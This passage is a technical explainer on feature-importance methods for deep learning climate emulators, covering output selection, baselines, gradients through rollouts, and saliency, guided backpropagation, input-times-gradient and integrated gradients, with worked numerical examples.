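# Post-hoc feature-importance methods for explaining deep learning climate emulators

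## What a climate emulator is and what an importance map shows

A climate emulator is a neural network that reproduces a climate model's output or a climate record, using a small fraction of the computation a climate model needs. Feature-importance methods score each input value by how much one of a trained emulator's predictions depends on it. An importance map plots these scores to show which places, variables and past months mattered to the prediction. The methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them after training without changing the network.

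The word "emulator" is older than its use for neural networks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines emulation as "reproducing the behavior of complex, process-based models" by simpler means. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that the term often refers to small physical models that track a few global statistics. Neural emulators instead learn statistical relationships from data, which makes them harder to inspect. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator* that earlier statistical emulators were linear and had few parameters. Researchers could therefore understand them directly, which is not possible with a network of several hundred million parameters.

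### Why researchers build emulators

A physical climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and solves equations for each cell, one time step after another. Higher resolution means more cells and shorter time steps, so the computation required rises steeply. For regional models, doubling the resolution can multiply it by about ten, according to Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*. A kilometre-scale model for the European programme Destination Earth needs about 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year, or roughly €25,000, according to CMIP (2026), the project that coordinates experiments among the world's climate modelling centres. CMIP's previous round produced around 40 petabytes of data, and Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024), in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, estimate that the simulations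 of one European consortium alone emitted 1,692 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

A single run of a climate model cannot separate the effect of greenhouse gases from chance, because two runs that start from almost the same weather soon drift apart. To estimate the risk of rare extremes, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026), in *GCMagicc v1*, want 100 or more runs per emissions scenario. Only a handful of physical models can supply that many, and only for a few scenarios. Other experiments need thousands of simulated years. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, warmed and cooled 109 patches of the sea surface one at a time to see how the planet's radiation balance responded, which took 2,616 simulated years. An emulator can finish such an experiment in a few days, while most physical models need weeks.

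### Three kinds of emulator

Xu and colleagues' emulator takes 36 consecutive monthly maps of sea surface temperature (SST) in the North Atlantic and predicts the map for one later month. The lead time, or the gap between the last input month and the predicted month, is one, six or nine months. Each map has 70 by 125 cells, so each prediction uses 315,000 input values.

A regional emulator adds spatial detail instead of predicting later weather. Global models are too coarse to show individual valleys and coasts, so modellers usually fill in the detail by running a second physical model over a limited area. Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, trained a network to replace that second model over the Alps. The network takes one day of coarse weather, described by 14 variables covering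 temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at several heights on a 10 by 13 grid. It computes the same day's near-surface temperature at 8,836 land points, roughly 12 kilometres apart.

The Ai2 Climate Emulator, whose second version is ACE2, steps through time as a physical model does. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 450 million parameters that takes the state of the global atmosphere on a one-degree grid with eight layers and computes the state six hours later. Sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide are supplied from outside the model. Each new state becomes the next input, in a chain called a rollout, and a simulated year takes 1,460 steps. ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years per day on one graphics processor. It runs about 100 times faster than a physical model with the same grid spacing and uses about 700 times less energy. One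 rollout ran for 1,000 years without drifting.

These designs limit what an importance map can contain. For the North Atlantic emulator, the scores cover places and months. For the Alpine emulator, they cover places and variables on a single day. For one step of ACE2, they cover places, heights and variables at a single instant, so finding out what mattered a month earlier requires tracing the dependence back through about 120 steps.

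### Where emulators stand in 2026

The best current emulators reproduce the recent climate well. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models that simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given observed sea surface temperatures. Most had smaller average errors than a conventional physical model, though the comparison somewhat favours the AI models because they were scored on the same record they were trained on. Emulators also cover more of the climate system than they used to. *SamudrACE* (2025) couples a three-dimensional ocean emulator to an atmosphere emulator and runs stably for centuries.

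These emulators are much less dependable outside the conditions of their training data. Some of the eight models underestimated the warming trend of recent decades. When Henn and colleagues raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by two or four degrees, the models disagreed widely, and three of them, including a version of ACE2, simulated implausible cooling over land. Regional emulators have a similar weakness. Rampal and colleagues compared 40 configurations and found that networks trained only on the past systematically underestimated future change, while those also trained on a simulated future did considerably better. Emulators are still rarely used in practice. Of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by mid-June 2026, Schmidt and colleagues counted two that used it to produce new knowledge.

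Low error on past data does not show whether an emulator has learned relationships that will still hold in a warmer climate. Importance maps are one way to investigate this.

### Gradients, convolutions and distant links

A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, take their values during training. A computer can differentiate the formula and so calculate how fast an output would change with each input. For one chosen output, the full list of these rates is the gradient. If warming one input cell by 0.1 °C would raise the predicted temperature by 0.03 °C, the entry for that cell is 0.3. (Training uses gradients too, but with respect to the weights. The gradients in importance maps are with respect to the inputs, and the weights stay fixed.)

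Many emulators process their maps with convolutions. A convolution slides a small window, often three cells by three, across the map and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The part of the input that can affect a given output cell is that cell's receptive field. With a three-by-three window, the receptive field is three cells by three after one layer, five by five after two, and seven by seven after three. Layers that shrink the map make it grow faster. Baño-Medina and colleagues' network ends in a dense layer, which removes this limit by connecting every cell to every output.

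The receptive field matters because the climate has teleconnections, which are physical links between distant regions. During El Niño, for example, the central tropical Pacific warms and rainfall over the tropical Atlantic tends to fall. A network whose receptive field does not reach from one region to the other cannot represent this link, even if it is clear in the data. Its importance map would be blank over the distant region because of the architecture, so the blank would not be evidence that the regions are unconnected.

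### From one prediction to a map of scores

The North Atlantic emulator provides the simplest example of an importance map. It takes 36 past monthly maps and predicts one future map. A researcher chooses one cell of the future map, such as one off the coast of Greenland. The feature-importance method then returns 36 maps of scores, one for each input month, on the same grid as the inputs. A high score for a cell in the map from ten months ago means that the prediction off Greenland depends strongly on that cell's temperature in that month.

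The emulator turns inputs x₁, …, xₙ into an output map, and f(x) is the one number the researcher picks from that map. The importance map is a list of scores A₁(x), …, Aₙ(x), one per input. Choosing a different output cell gives another 36 maps. A complete set for a single date would hold 315,000 scores for each of 8,750 cells, or about 2.8 billion, so any figure in a paper shows a very small selection.

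Importance maps are also called heatmaps, relevance maps or saliency maps. The term "saliency map" causes confusion because "saliency" is also the name of one particular method, the plain gradient. Baño-Medina and colleagues, for example, use the term for maps they compute with a different method, integrated gradients.

A set of maps for one prediction is a local explanation, even if the maps cover the whole planet. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many predictions. The difference matters because a neural network is nonlinear, so its response to one input can depend on the state of all the others. For example, a cell near the ice edge might affect a prediction strongly in a year when the ice is about to melt and hardly at all in a colder one. The usual way to get a global explanation is to compute maps for many dates and average them, as both Xu and colleagues and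 Baño-Medina and colleagues did over their training data.

### Sensitivity and attribution

"How much the prediction depends on this input" can mean two things. Sensitivity is how much the output would change for a small change in the input. Attribution compares the prediction with one made from a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as distinct families of method, and a linear model shows why.

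Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let x′ be the reference. Then

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ).

The sensitivity to input i is its coefficient wᵢ. The attribution to input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the coefficient times the input's departure from its reference value. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the predictions for x and x′.

Suppose such a model predicts next month's temperature in one cell as 0.6 times this month's temperature nearby, plus 0.2 times this month's temperature in a distant region, plus a constant. This month the nearby water is 0.1 °C above its long-term average and the distant water is 3 °C above. Compared with the same month last year, the nearby water is 1 °C warmer and the distant water is unchanged.

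| Input | Sensitivity | Attribution, reference = long-term average | Attribution, reference = last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby water | 0.6 | 0.06 °C | 0.6 °C |
| Distant water | 0.2 | 0.6 °C | 0 °C |

The nearby water matters three times as much as the distant water when importance is measured by sensitivity. The distant water matters ten times as much as the nearby water when importance is measured by attribution against the long-term average, because the distant water is unusual this month. Attribution against last year assigns the whole difference to the nearby water. All three results are correct for the same model and the same month, so a reader who does not know which quantity a map shows, or which reference it uses, can easily draw the opposite conclusion from the one the numbers support.

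In a linear model the sensitivities are also the same on every date, so the local and global explanations of sensitivity are the same. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input state, and multiplying it by the input's departure from the reference gives scores that may not add up to the difference between the predictions. Several attribution methods exist because there are several ways to correct this.

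The two quantities differ greatly in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. They compared the plain gradient with attributions that weight the gradient by the size of the input. The two sets of signed scores were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02.

### Three claims a map may support

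Authors who publish an importance map usually attach an interpretation to it, and the interpretation can make claims of very different reach.

The narrowest claim about an importance map is that its scores correctly describe how this trained network arrived at this prediction. If a sensitivity map gives one patch of ocean high scores and another low scores, a small change to the first patch should move the prediction more than an equal change to the second. A researcher can check this with the emulator alone. If the check fails, either the explanation method is faulty or someone misapplied it.

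One map cannot show that the network depends on this input in general, because it describes one date and one output cell. That broader claim needs evidence from many dates and places. If the claim is about a type of emulator rather than a single trained copy, it also needs evidence from several trainings. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of ACE2 on the same simulation, differing only in their random starting weights, and one reproduced the year-to-year variations much less well than the other three. Copies that differ this much in skill may well differ in what they depend on.

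The most ambitious claim is that the climate works this way. Examining the network cannot establish this, because a network can exploit a correlation that has no physical cause. Henn and colleagues give an example from experience. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network can use its concentration to identify the date and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, took place. An importance map that gave carbon dioxide a high score would then describe the network accurately, and the network would depend on carbon dioxide in general, but the map would not be evidence that carbon dioxide had caused those events. Support for a claim about the climate has to come from outside the emulator, from observations, physical theory or experiments with physical models. Van Loon and colleagues, for instance, compared ACE2's response to their ocean patches with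 the responses of five physical models.

Accurate forecasts do not show that a network's explanations are correct. Higgs and colleagues could calculate the correct sensitivities and attributions for the Lorenz-63 system because its true equations are known. Their network forecast the system almost perfectly, but its explanations could be furthest from the correct ones in the states where its forecasts were best.

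## Setting the question: the output, the time steps and the baseline

Before computing an importance map, a researcher has to choose which output to explain, which input times to score and, for an attribution, which baseline (reference input) to compare the prediction with. Any of these choices can change the map completely, even if the emulator and the method stay the same.

### Reducing a map to one number

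Most feature-importance methods became popular in image classification, where a network returns one score per class and the researcher explains one of those scores. The methods therefore need a single number, f(x). An emulator returns a map of values M₁(x), …, Mₘ(x), which the researcher must first reduce to one number.

The simplest choice is a single cell, as in the North Atlantic study by Xu and colleagues. Another is the mean over an area. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, averaged a regional weather forecast over a box around Paris and explained that average. Both are special cases of a weighted sum,

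f(x) = c₁M₁(x) + … + cₘMₘ(x).

For a single cell, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For an area mean, the weights inside the box are either equal or proportional to the area of each cell. Area weights matter for large regions because cells on a latitude-longitude grid narrow towards the poles, so an unweighted global mean counts the polar regions too heavily. Some weights can be negative, for example to explain the temperature difference between two regions.

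The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

∂f/∂xᵢ = c₁ ∂M₁/∂xᵢ + … + cₘ ∂Mₘ/∂xᵢ.

When the output is the mean over a box, effects of opposite sign cancel. Suppose that warming one input cell by 1 °C raises the predicted temperature by 0.4 °C in the northern half of the box and lowers it by 0.4 °C in the southern half, as might happen when a warm current shifts north. Maps for individual output cells would show a strong dependence on that input cell, but the map for the box mean would show none. The zero is correct for the mean, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that the emulator ignores the cell.

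A researcher can avoid the cancellation by computing a separate map for each output and then adding up the absolute values, as Higgs and colleagues did for their three-variable Lorenz-63 emulator. However, the sum does not show the direction of an effect or which output it acts on. In their results, the variable y had the highest summed score of the inputs, but the separate maps showed that most of its importance came from its effect on one output, z.

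The choice of output can also change a practical conclusion. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the ocean by 4 °C in JAX-GCM, a differentiable physical atmosphere model. They then used gradients to find a pattern of ocean cooling, across five latitude bands, that would return land temperatures to normal. When they minimised the error in average land temperature, 34% of the cooling went into the equatorial band, which dried out the tropical rain belt. When they also penalised differences in the error from place to place, the cooling spread across the bands and the rainfall error at the equator shrank almost tenfold. Both versions removed a similar share of the average land warming. An average lets land that is too warm in one region offset land that is too cold in another, so its gradient carries no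 information about where the errors are.

### What explaining every cell costs

Explaining every output cell would avoid the choice, but it would require the full Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with one row per output and one column per input. A single backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, gives one row or one weighted sum of rows. Explaining a single-number output therefore takes little computation and doesn't require building the whole matrix, as Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*.

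For a map of 70 by 125 cells, the whole matrix takes 8,750 backward passes per date. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between the baseline and the input, so with 64 points it takes 560,000 passes. Storage is also a problem, because at four bytes per score the maps would fill about 11 gigabytes for one date of the North Atlantic emulator and about 14 terabytes for its 1,280 training samples. The true figures are somewhat lower because some of the cells are land. Xu and colleagues examined a handful of cells and left a comparison of all ocean cells to future work.

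A compromise is to divide the map into small boxes and explain the mean of each. Boxes of five by five cells would reduce 8,750 outputs to 350, and effects could then cancel only within a box.

### A map for every input month

When an emulator takes a stack of past months as a single input, one backward pass scores each month separately. For the North Atlantic emulator, this produces 36 maps.

The number of maps grows quickly when there are several input variables. Chen and colleagues studied CTEFNet, a network that takes 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the Niño 3.4 index for each of the next 24 months. This El Niño index is the average sea surface temperature anomaly in a box in the tropical Pacific. Each predicted month therefore has 108 maps, one for each field in each input month.

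Chen and colleagues kept the months separate, which showed when each region began to matter to the prediction. A single map summed over the year would have hidden this timing. They averaged the gradients over 11 El Niño events and found weak scores 10 to 12 months ahead. From about nine months ahead, the scores for sea surface temperature were positive in the eastern tropical Pacific and negative in the tropical North Atlantic, meaning that a slightly cooler Atlantic would raise the predicted index.

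### Gradients through a rollout

Tracing importance back in time is harder when an emulator advances in short steps. Let F be one step of the emulator, so that xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ), and let g pick the number to explain from the state after K steps. The output is then f(x₀) = g(x_K), and the chain rule gives

∇f(x₀) = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ ⋯ J_{K−1}ᵀ ∇g(x_K),

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of a single step at the state xₖ, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The computer works from right to left, which means backwards in time. Weather scientists call the same calculation in a physical model an adjoint. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) identifies the one-step Jacobian as the quantity that governs how errors spread through a rollout, and notes that researchers rarely examine it when they evaluate emulators.

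A long product of this kind tends to grow or vanish. Over 120 six-hour steps, or 30 days, a perturbation would grow to about 350 times its original size if each step multiplied it by 1.05, and shrink to about 1/470 if each step multiplied it by 0.95. Errors in the one-step derivative also compound, a problem that *Invertible continuous latent dynamic for long-term data assimilation in complex physical systems* (2026) raises. In the simplest case, a derivative that is 1% too large at every step is 3.3 times too large after 120 steps.

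The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its state should grow even in a sound emulator, and *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) warns against treating a growing error as proof of a defective model. But this growth does limit what a gradient can show about the climate. The weather on a particular day a month ahead may depend enormously on tiny details of today's state, while the average effect of a lasting change, such as a warmer ocean, stays moderate. Dubey and colleagues explain that the gradient of a single long run reflects the sensitivity to those details rather than the average effect.

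They measured where this happens in JAX-GCM. They computed the gradient with respect to the ocean temperature in each of their five bands, then reran the model with each band 1 °C warmer and 1 °C cooler and compared the actual changes with the gradient. The correlation was 0.91 for 7-day runs, 0.87 for 14-day runs and 0.49 for 28-day runs, where the gradient often had the wrong sign. It still contained some information, since a version of their procedure with 30-day segments removed 95% of the land warming. The test used a physical model, and an emulator could have a somewhat different limit, but an importance map traced back a month through a single rollout needs a check of this kind before anyone interprets its details.

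Long rollouts also need more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every step. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) adjusts the starting states of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and uses a coarser one-degree version partly to save memory.

A sequence of importance maps from a rollout can keep either the output or the starting state fixed. Chen and colleagues fixed the output in an experiment with simulated convection, computing the gradient of the output at step 20 with respect to the state at each earlier step. In the physical reference, the important region began upstream and closed in on the target as the forecast time approached. Fixing the starting state instead means explaining successively later outputs. The choice has to be stated in the caption, since both sequences look like importance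 moving across a map.

### GeoXplain and the missing input time

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that computes and displays importance maps for Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. The user picks a variable, a height, a time and either a point or a box, and the tool explains the value at the point or the mean over the box. For rollouts, it keeps the starting state fixed. The paper's example explains the humidity over Zurich in July 2024, about 1,500 metres above sea level. For the first forecast step, integrated gradients gave positive scores to temperatures south-east of the city and negative scores to a region near Lyon. At longer lead times, these patches weakened and stronger scores appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there towards Zurich, so the shift is physically plausible, though Koprolin and colleagues caution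 that visual agreement does not establish a mechanism.

Aurora takes two successive atmospheric states as input, but GeoXplain exports scores only for the later one. Koprolin and colleagues chose the later state because it is the model's current state and because its maps looked more interpretable in early tests. These are reasons of presentation and do not show that the earlier state matters less.

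A map of the contributions from one time step can hide how the model uses the others. Suppose a model extends the recent trend by predicting twice the current temperature anomaly minus the previous one. If the anomaly rose from 3 °C to 4 °C, the model predicts 5 °C. Measured against a baseline of zero at both times, the current state contributes +8 °C and the previous state −3 °C. A map of the current state alone would show a contribution of 8 °C to a prediction of 5 °C and would not reveal that the model was using a trend.

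The same thing happens in GeoXplain's integrated gradients. The calculation moves both input times from the baseline to their actual values, so the scores add up to the change in the prediction only when they include both times. Koprolin and colleagues state that the exported scores need not add up to that change on their own. Scores for both times can be exported. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes gradients of GraphCast forecasts with respect to the current state and the state six hours earlier.

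### Scoring sensors and scoring training examples

Some emulators take scattered sensor readings as input instead of complete maps. In *Extending Two Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Deep Climate Emulators*, a 2025 workshop paper, Xu, Qiu and colleagues studied a network that reconstructs a continuous climate field from a few such readings. It is an implicit neural network, which represents a field as a function of position and so can give the field's value at any point. *Studying the Impact of Latent Representations in Implicit Neural Networks* (2024) describes a related design in which one part of the network condenses the sensor readings and another part produces the field. With such a network, the output to explain can be the value at any location, and the natural inputs to score are the sensor readings.

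Xu, Qiu and colleagues applied feature attribution to their network along with a second method, influence functions. Feature attribution scores the inputs to one prediction while the trained network stays as it is. Influence functions score the training examples, by estimating how the prediction would change if one of them had been absent from training. Retraining the network without each example would be far too slow, so the method uses an approximation:

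change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the example to leave out, n is the number of training examples, and L(z) is the network's error on z. Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, not its inputs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. For a large network, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it as well.

The two methods can help with different problems. If a reconstruction is wrong in one region, feature attribution might show that it depends heavily on one distant sensor, while influence functions might show that the error comes from a few unusual months in the training data. A high influence score for a training month does not mean that the month is an input to the prediction, so the two kinds of score do not belong on the same map.

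### Why attribution needs a baseline

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that an attribution question has no answer until the researcher chooses a baseline. This is true even of a linear model, as the example of nearby and distant water showed. In such a model, input i contributes wᵢxᵢ only if the baseline is zero. The need for a baseline therefore comes from the attribution task and would remain even if the network were perfectly transparent.

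To show how much the choice matters, they used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The simulations share the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differ in their natural variations. A small network, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, took one simulation's map of annual temperatures and predicted the global average temperature across all 80 simulations for that year. To do this well, it had to separate the warming common to all the simulations from chance events such as an El Niño. They trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was about 0.07 °C.

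They then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in the last simulation, against four baselines. Three of them came from the same simulation.

| Baseline | Prediction at baseline | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
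| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the researcher is asking why the network predicted 15.4 °C and not 0 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues concluded that the network had learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet well above freezing. But the tropics may score highly simply because they are far from the baseline. Every score includes the local departure from the baseline as a factor, and this departure is 25 °C or more in the tropics but small in places close to freezing, so the tropics would score highly even if the network gave every cell the same weight.

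The 1850–1880 baseline is used to find which regions made 2022 warmer than the early industrial climate. Surprisingly, the high latitudes scored almost nothing, although they had warmed a great deal. A large departure from the baseline with a small score means that the network's average gradient there was close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that polar temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a good guide to the global trend.

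The comparison with 2025 is meant to explain why 2022 was slightly cooler. The eastern tropical Pacific differed strongly between the two years because of El Niño variability, but the region did not stand out in the scores. This supports the view that the network had learned to ignore El Niño, which the zero baseline could not have shown so clearly.

Mamalakis and colleagues computed all these maps with two methods, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which averages each input's contribution over many combinations of inputs. For any one baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps. The baseline mattered far more than the method, at least for this small and nearly linear network. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only when they use the same baseline, and some methods set one implicitly. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for instance, assumes a baseline of zero, as does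 the usual form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer.

### What zero stands for

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the researcher prepared the data. Suppose the sea surface in one cell is 18 °C in March. The March average for that cell is 17 °C, and the average over all cells and months in the training data is 14 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C.

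| Form of the input | Value given to the network | What zero stands for | Departure from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature | 18 | Water at 0 °C | 18 °C |
| Anomaly | 1 | The usual March temperature in this cell | 1 °C |
| Standardised | 0.8 | The average over all cells and months | 4 °C |

Raw inputs in kelvin would be worse, since zero would then be absolute zero. With anomalies, a zero baseline is usually sensible, because the scores then show how an unusual month differs from a normal one. With standardised inputs, the meaning of zero depends on which average the researcher subtracted. If it was a single average for the whole map, as in this example, a tropical cell will differ from the baseline every month simply because it is in the tropics. Zero again means normal conditions if each cell and calendar month had its own average.

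With a zero baseline, any input equal to zero also scores zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the resulting scores do not separate an input's importance to the model from its difference from zero. When the inputs are anomalies, a region at its normal temperature always scores zero, even if the prediction would have been quite different had the region been warm.

Signs are easy to misread when inputs can be negative. If a region is 2 °C colder than normal and the network's coefficient for it is −0.3, its contribution is +0.6 °C, so the cold region raised the prediction. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which uses the long-term average of each field as its baseline, gives the general rule that a positive score raises the prediction relative to the output at the baseline and a negative score lowers it.

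### Averages that never occur

An average state is a seemingly neutral baseline that may never occur in the climate. If a cell near the ice edge is frozen in half of all Marches and open in the other half, its average is half covered with ice, which may be rare in any actual March. Averaging thousands of daily weather maps removes the storms and fronts found on every real day. In the Lorenz-63 system, the state circles one of two lobes, occasionally switching, and the average lies between them.

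Attribution scores have to add up to the difference between the network's output for the input being explained and its output at the baseline. If nothing like the baseline occurred in training, the baseline output is an extrapolation, and any error in it spreads over the scores. The zero baseline in the global-temperature experiment has this weakness, since no simulated year was at 0 °C everywhere.

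Higgs and colleagues suggest using a realistic state as the baseline where possible, such as a reference forecast, another simulation of the same period or an average that changes with the day of the year. In a test with their Lorenz-63 emulator, they replaced the average state with a real state at the far edge of the left lobe. With the average state, integrated gradients had given roughly similar importance to the two lobes. With the new baseline, importance was close to zero near the chosen state and grew towards the right lobe. When they instead used SHAP with real states close to the one they were explaining, the pattern resembled a plain sensitivity map, because the baselines differed only slightly from the current state.

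GeoXplain makes its baseline by blurring the forecast's own input over about 2.5 degrees. The scores therefore measure what relatively small features add to the forecast. A warm anomaly covering half a continent would survive the blurring almost unchanged and score very little, however much the forecast depended on it. The tool also blurs only the variables the user selects and leaves the rest at their actual values, so the selection is part of the baseline. For one winter humidity forecast over the Alps, the difference to be explained was −0.28 grams of water per kilogram of air when Koprolin and colleagues selected humidity alone, and −0.31 when they selected five variables.

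## Computing importance from gradients

The importance maps that require the least computation plot the raw gradient from a single backward pass. Most attribution methods start with the same calculation, then correct for cases where the derivative poorly reflects how much an input contributed.

A function small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ:

f(a, b) = max(0, a − 1) + 0.5b.

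Suppose an emulator uses the air temperatures a and b at two places to predict the temperature f at a third, all in °C. The value of a has no effect until it passes 1 °C, and each degree above that adds a degree to f. At a = 3 and b = 2, f is 2 + 1 = 3, where the 2 comes from a.

The operation max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which many networks apply to the weighted sums in each layer. The −1 inside it is a bias, a constant that training adjusts along with the weights. A network with ReLUs is a much larger function of the same kind, linear between its thousands of thresholds.

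### Saliency and saturation

Saliency is the gradient itself:

Aᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In the example, the saliency is (1, 0.5). Saliency uses no baseline, and the scores need not add up to a particular total. Some software returns the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether warming an input would raise or lower the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) omits the absolute version from its comparison for this reason.

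Saliency depends on the units of each input, so a gradient per degree and a gradient per pascal are not comparable. Emulators usually take standardised inputs, so the computed gradient is usually the change in output per standard deviation of the input. Dividing it by the variable's standard deviation converts it back to physical units. A map that compares several variables should be labelled as using standardised or physical units, because the conversion can change how the variables rank.

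Saliency's main weakness is that it describes only the effect of very small changes. At a = 0.5, the saliency of a is zero, but warming that place by 2 °C would raise the prediction by 1.5 °C. Sea ice can behave the same way. Warming the air from −10 °C to −9 °C may melt nothing, while warming it to 2 °C would melt a great deal.

Gradients can miss an important input because of saturation, which occurs when the input has already had its full effect and the output has stopped changing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero even though x accounts for the whole output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a worse case, a small two-input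 network equivalent to 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough by itself. Two neighbouring ocean cells that carry the same signal could therefore both score zero.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how a derivative passes back through a ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass and s the derivative arriving from the output side. Ordinary backpropagation passes s on if z is positive and passes zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation passes s on only if z and s are both positive.

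In the example both conditions hold, so the scores are (1, 0.5), the same as for saliency. If a had the opposite effect, making the function 0.5b − max(0, a − 1), the gradient would be (−1, 0.5) and guided backpropagation would give (0, 0.5). Input a would score zero, despite having the stronger effect, because that effect is cooling.

Negative scores can still appear because the weights between the inputs and the lowest ReLUs can be negative. A blue patch on a guided-backpropagation map therefore does not prove that the method has kept all the cooling effects. The method needs no baseline and does not satisfy completeness, the property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. It also does not solve saturation, because a ReLU that was off in the forward pass still blocks the derivative.

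A more basic doubt is whether these maps depend enough on what the network learned to be good evidence about it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an experiment on image classifiers in which guided backpropagation gave visually similar maps after random values had replaced the trained weights.

### Input times gradient

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input turns a sensitivity into an attribution:

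Aᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In the example, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for a and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for b. They add up to 4, but the output rises only from 0 at (0, 0) to the predicted 3. The sum is too high because the method applies the gradient at a = 3, which is 1, to the whole rise from 0 to 3, including the first degree, which is below the threshold and had no effect. In a ReLU network, the prediction minus the sum of the scores always equals the part of the output that comes from the biases, here 3 − 4 = −1. The scores add up correctly in a linear model if the baseline is zero, and also in a ReLU network without biases.

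The method implicitly uses a baseline of zero, so its scores depend on the units of the data. If the emulator took the same two temperatures in kelvin, with its biases adjusted to give identical predictions, the scores would be 276.15 and about 137.6, which add up to about 414 for a prediction of 3. The saliency would still be (1, 0.5).

The scores can also jump when the prediction hardly changes. When a rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its score goes from 0 to 1.01, although the prediction rises by only 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same artefact for a single ReLU with a bias of −10, where the jump is ten times as large. The importance maps of two almost identical months could therefore differ sharply in a cell whose value is near a threshold.

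### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the error by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the input:

Aᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), input a passes its threshold a third of the way. Its gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, an average of 2/3, so its score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. The gradient of b is 0.5 throughout, and its score is 1. The scores (2, 1) add up to 3, as they should.

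With a baseline of (2, 2), a stays above its threshold along the whole path and b does not change, so the scores are (1, 0), which add up to f(3, 2) − f(2, 2) = 1. The baseline also determines whether the method can solve the problem at a = 0.5. With a baseline of zero, a still scores 0, because the path from 0 to 0.5 never crosses the threshold. With a baseline of (2, 2), a scores −1, because the prediction is a degree lower than it would be with a at 2 °C.

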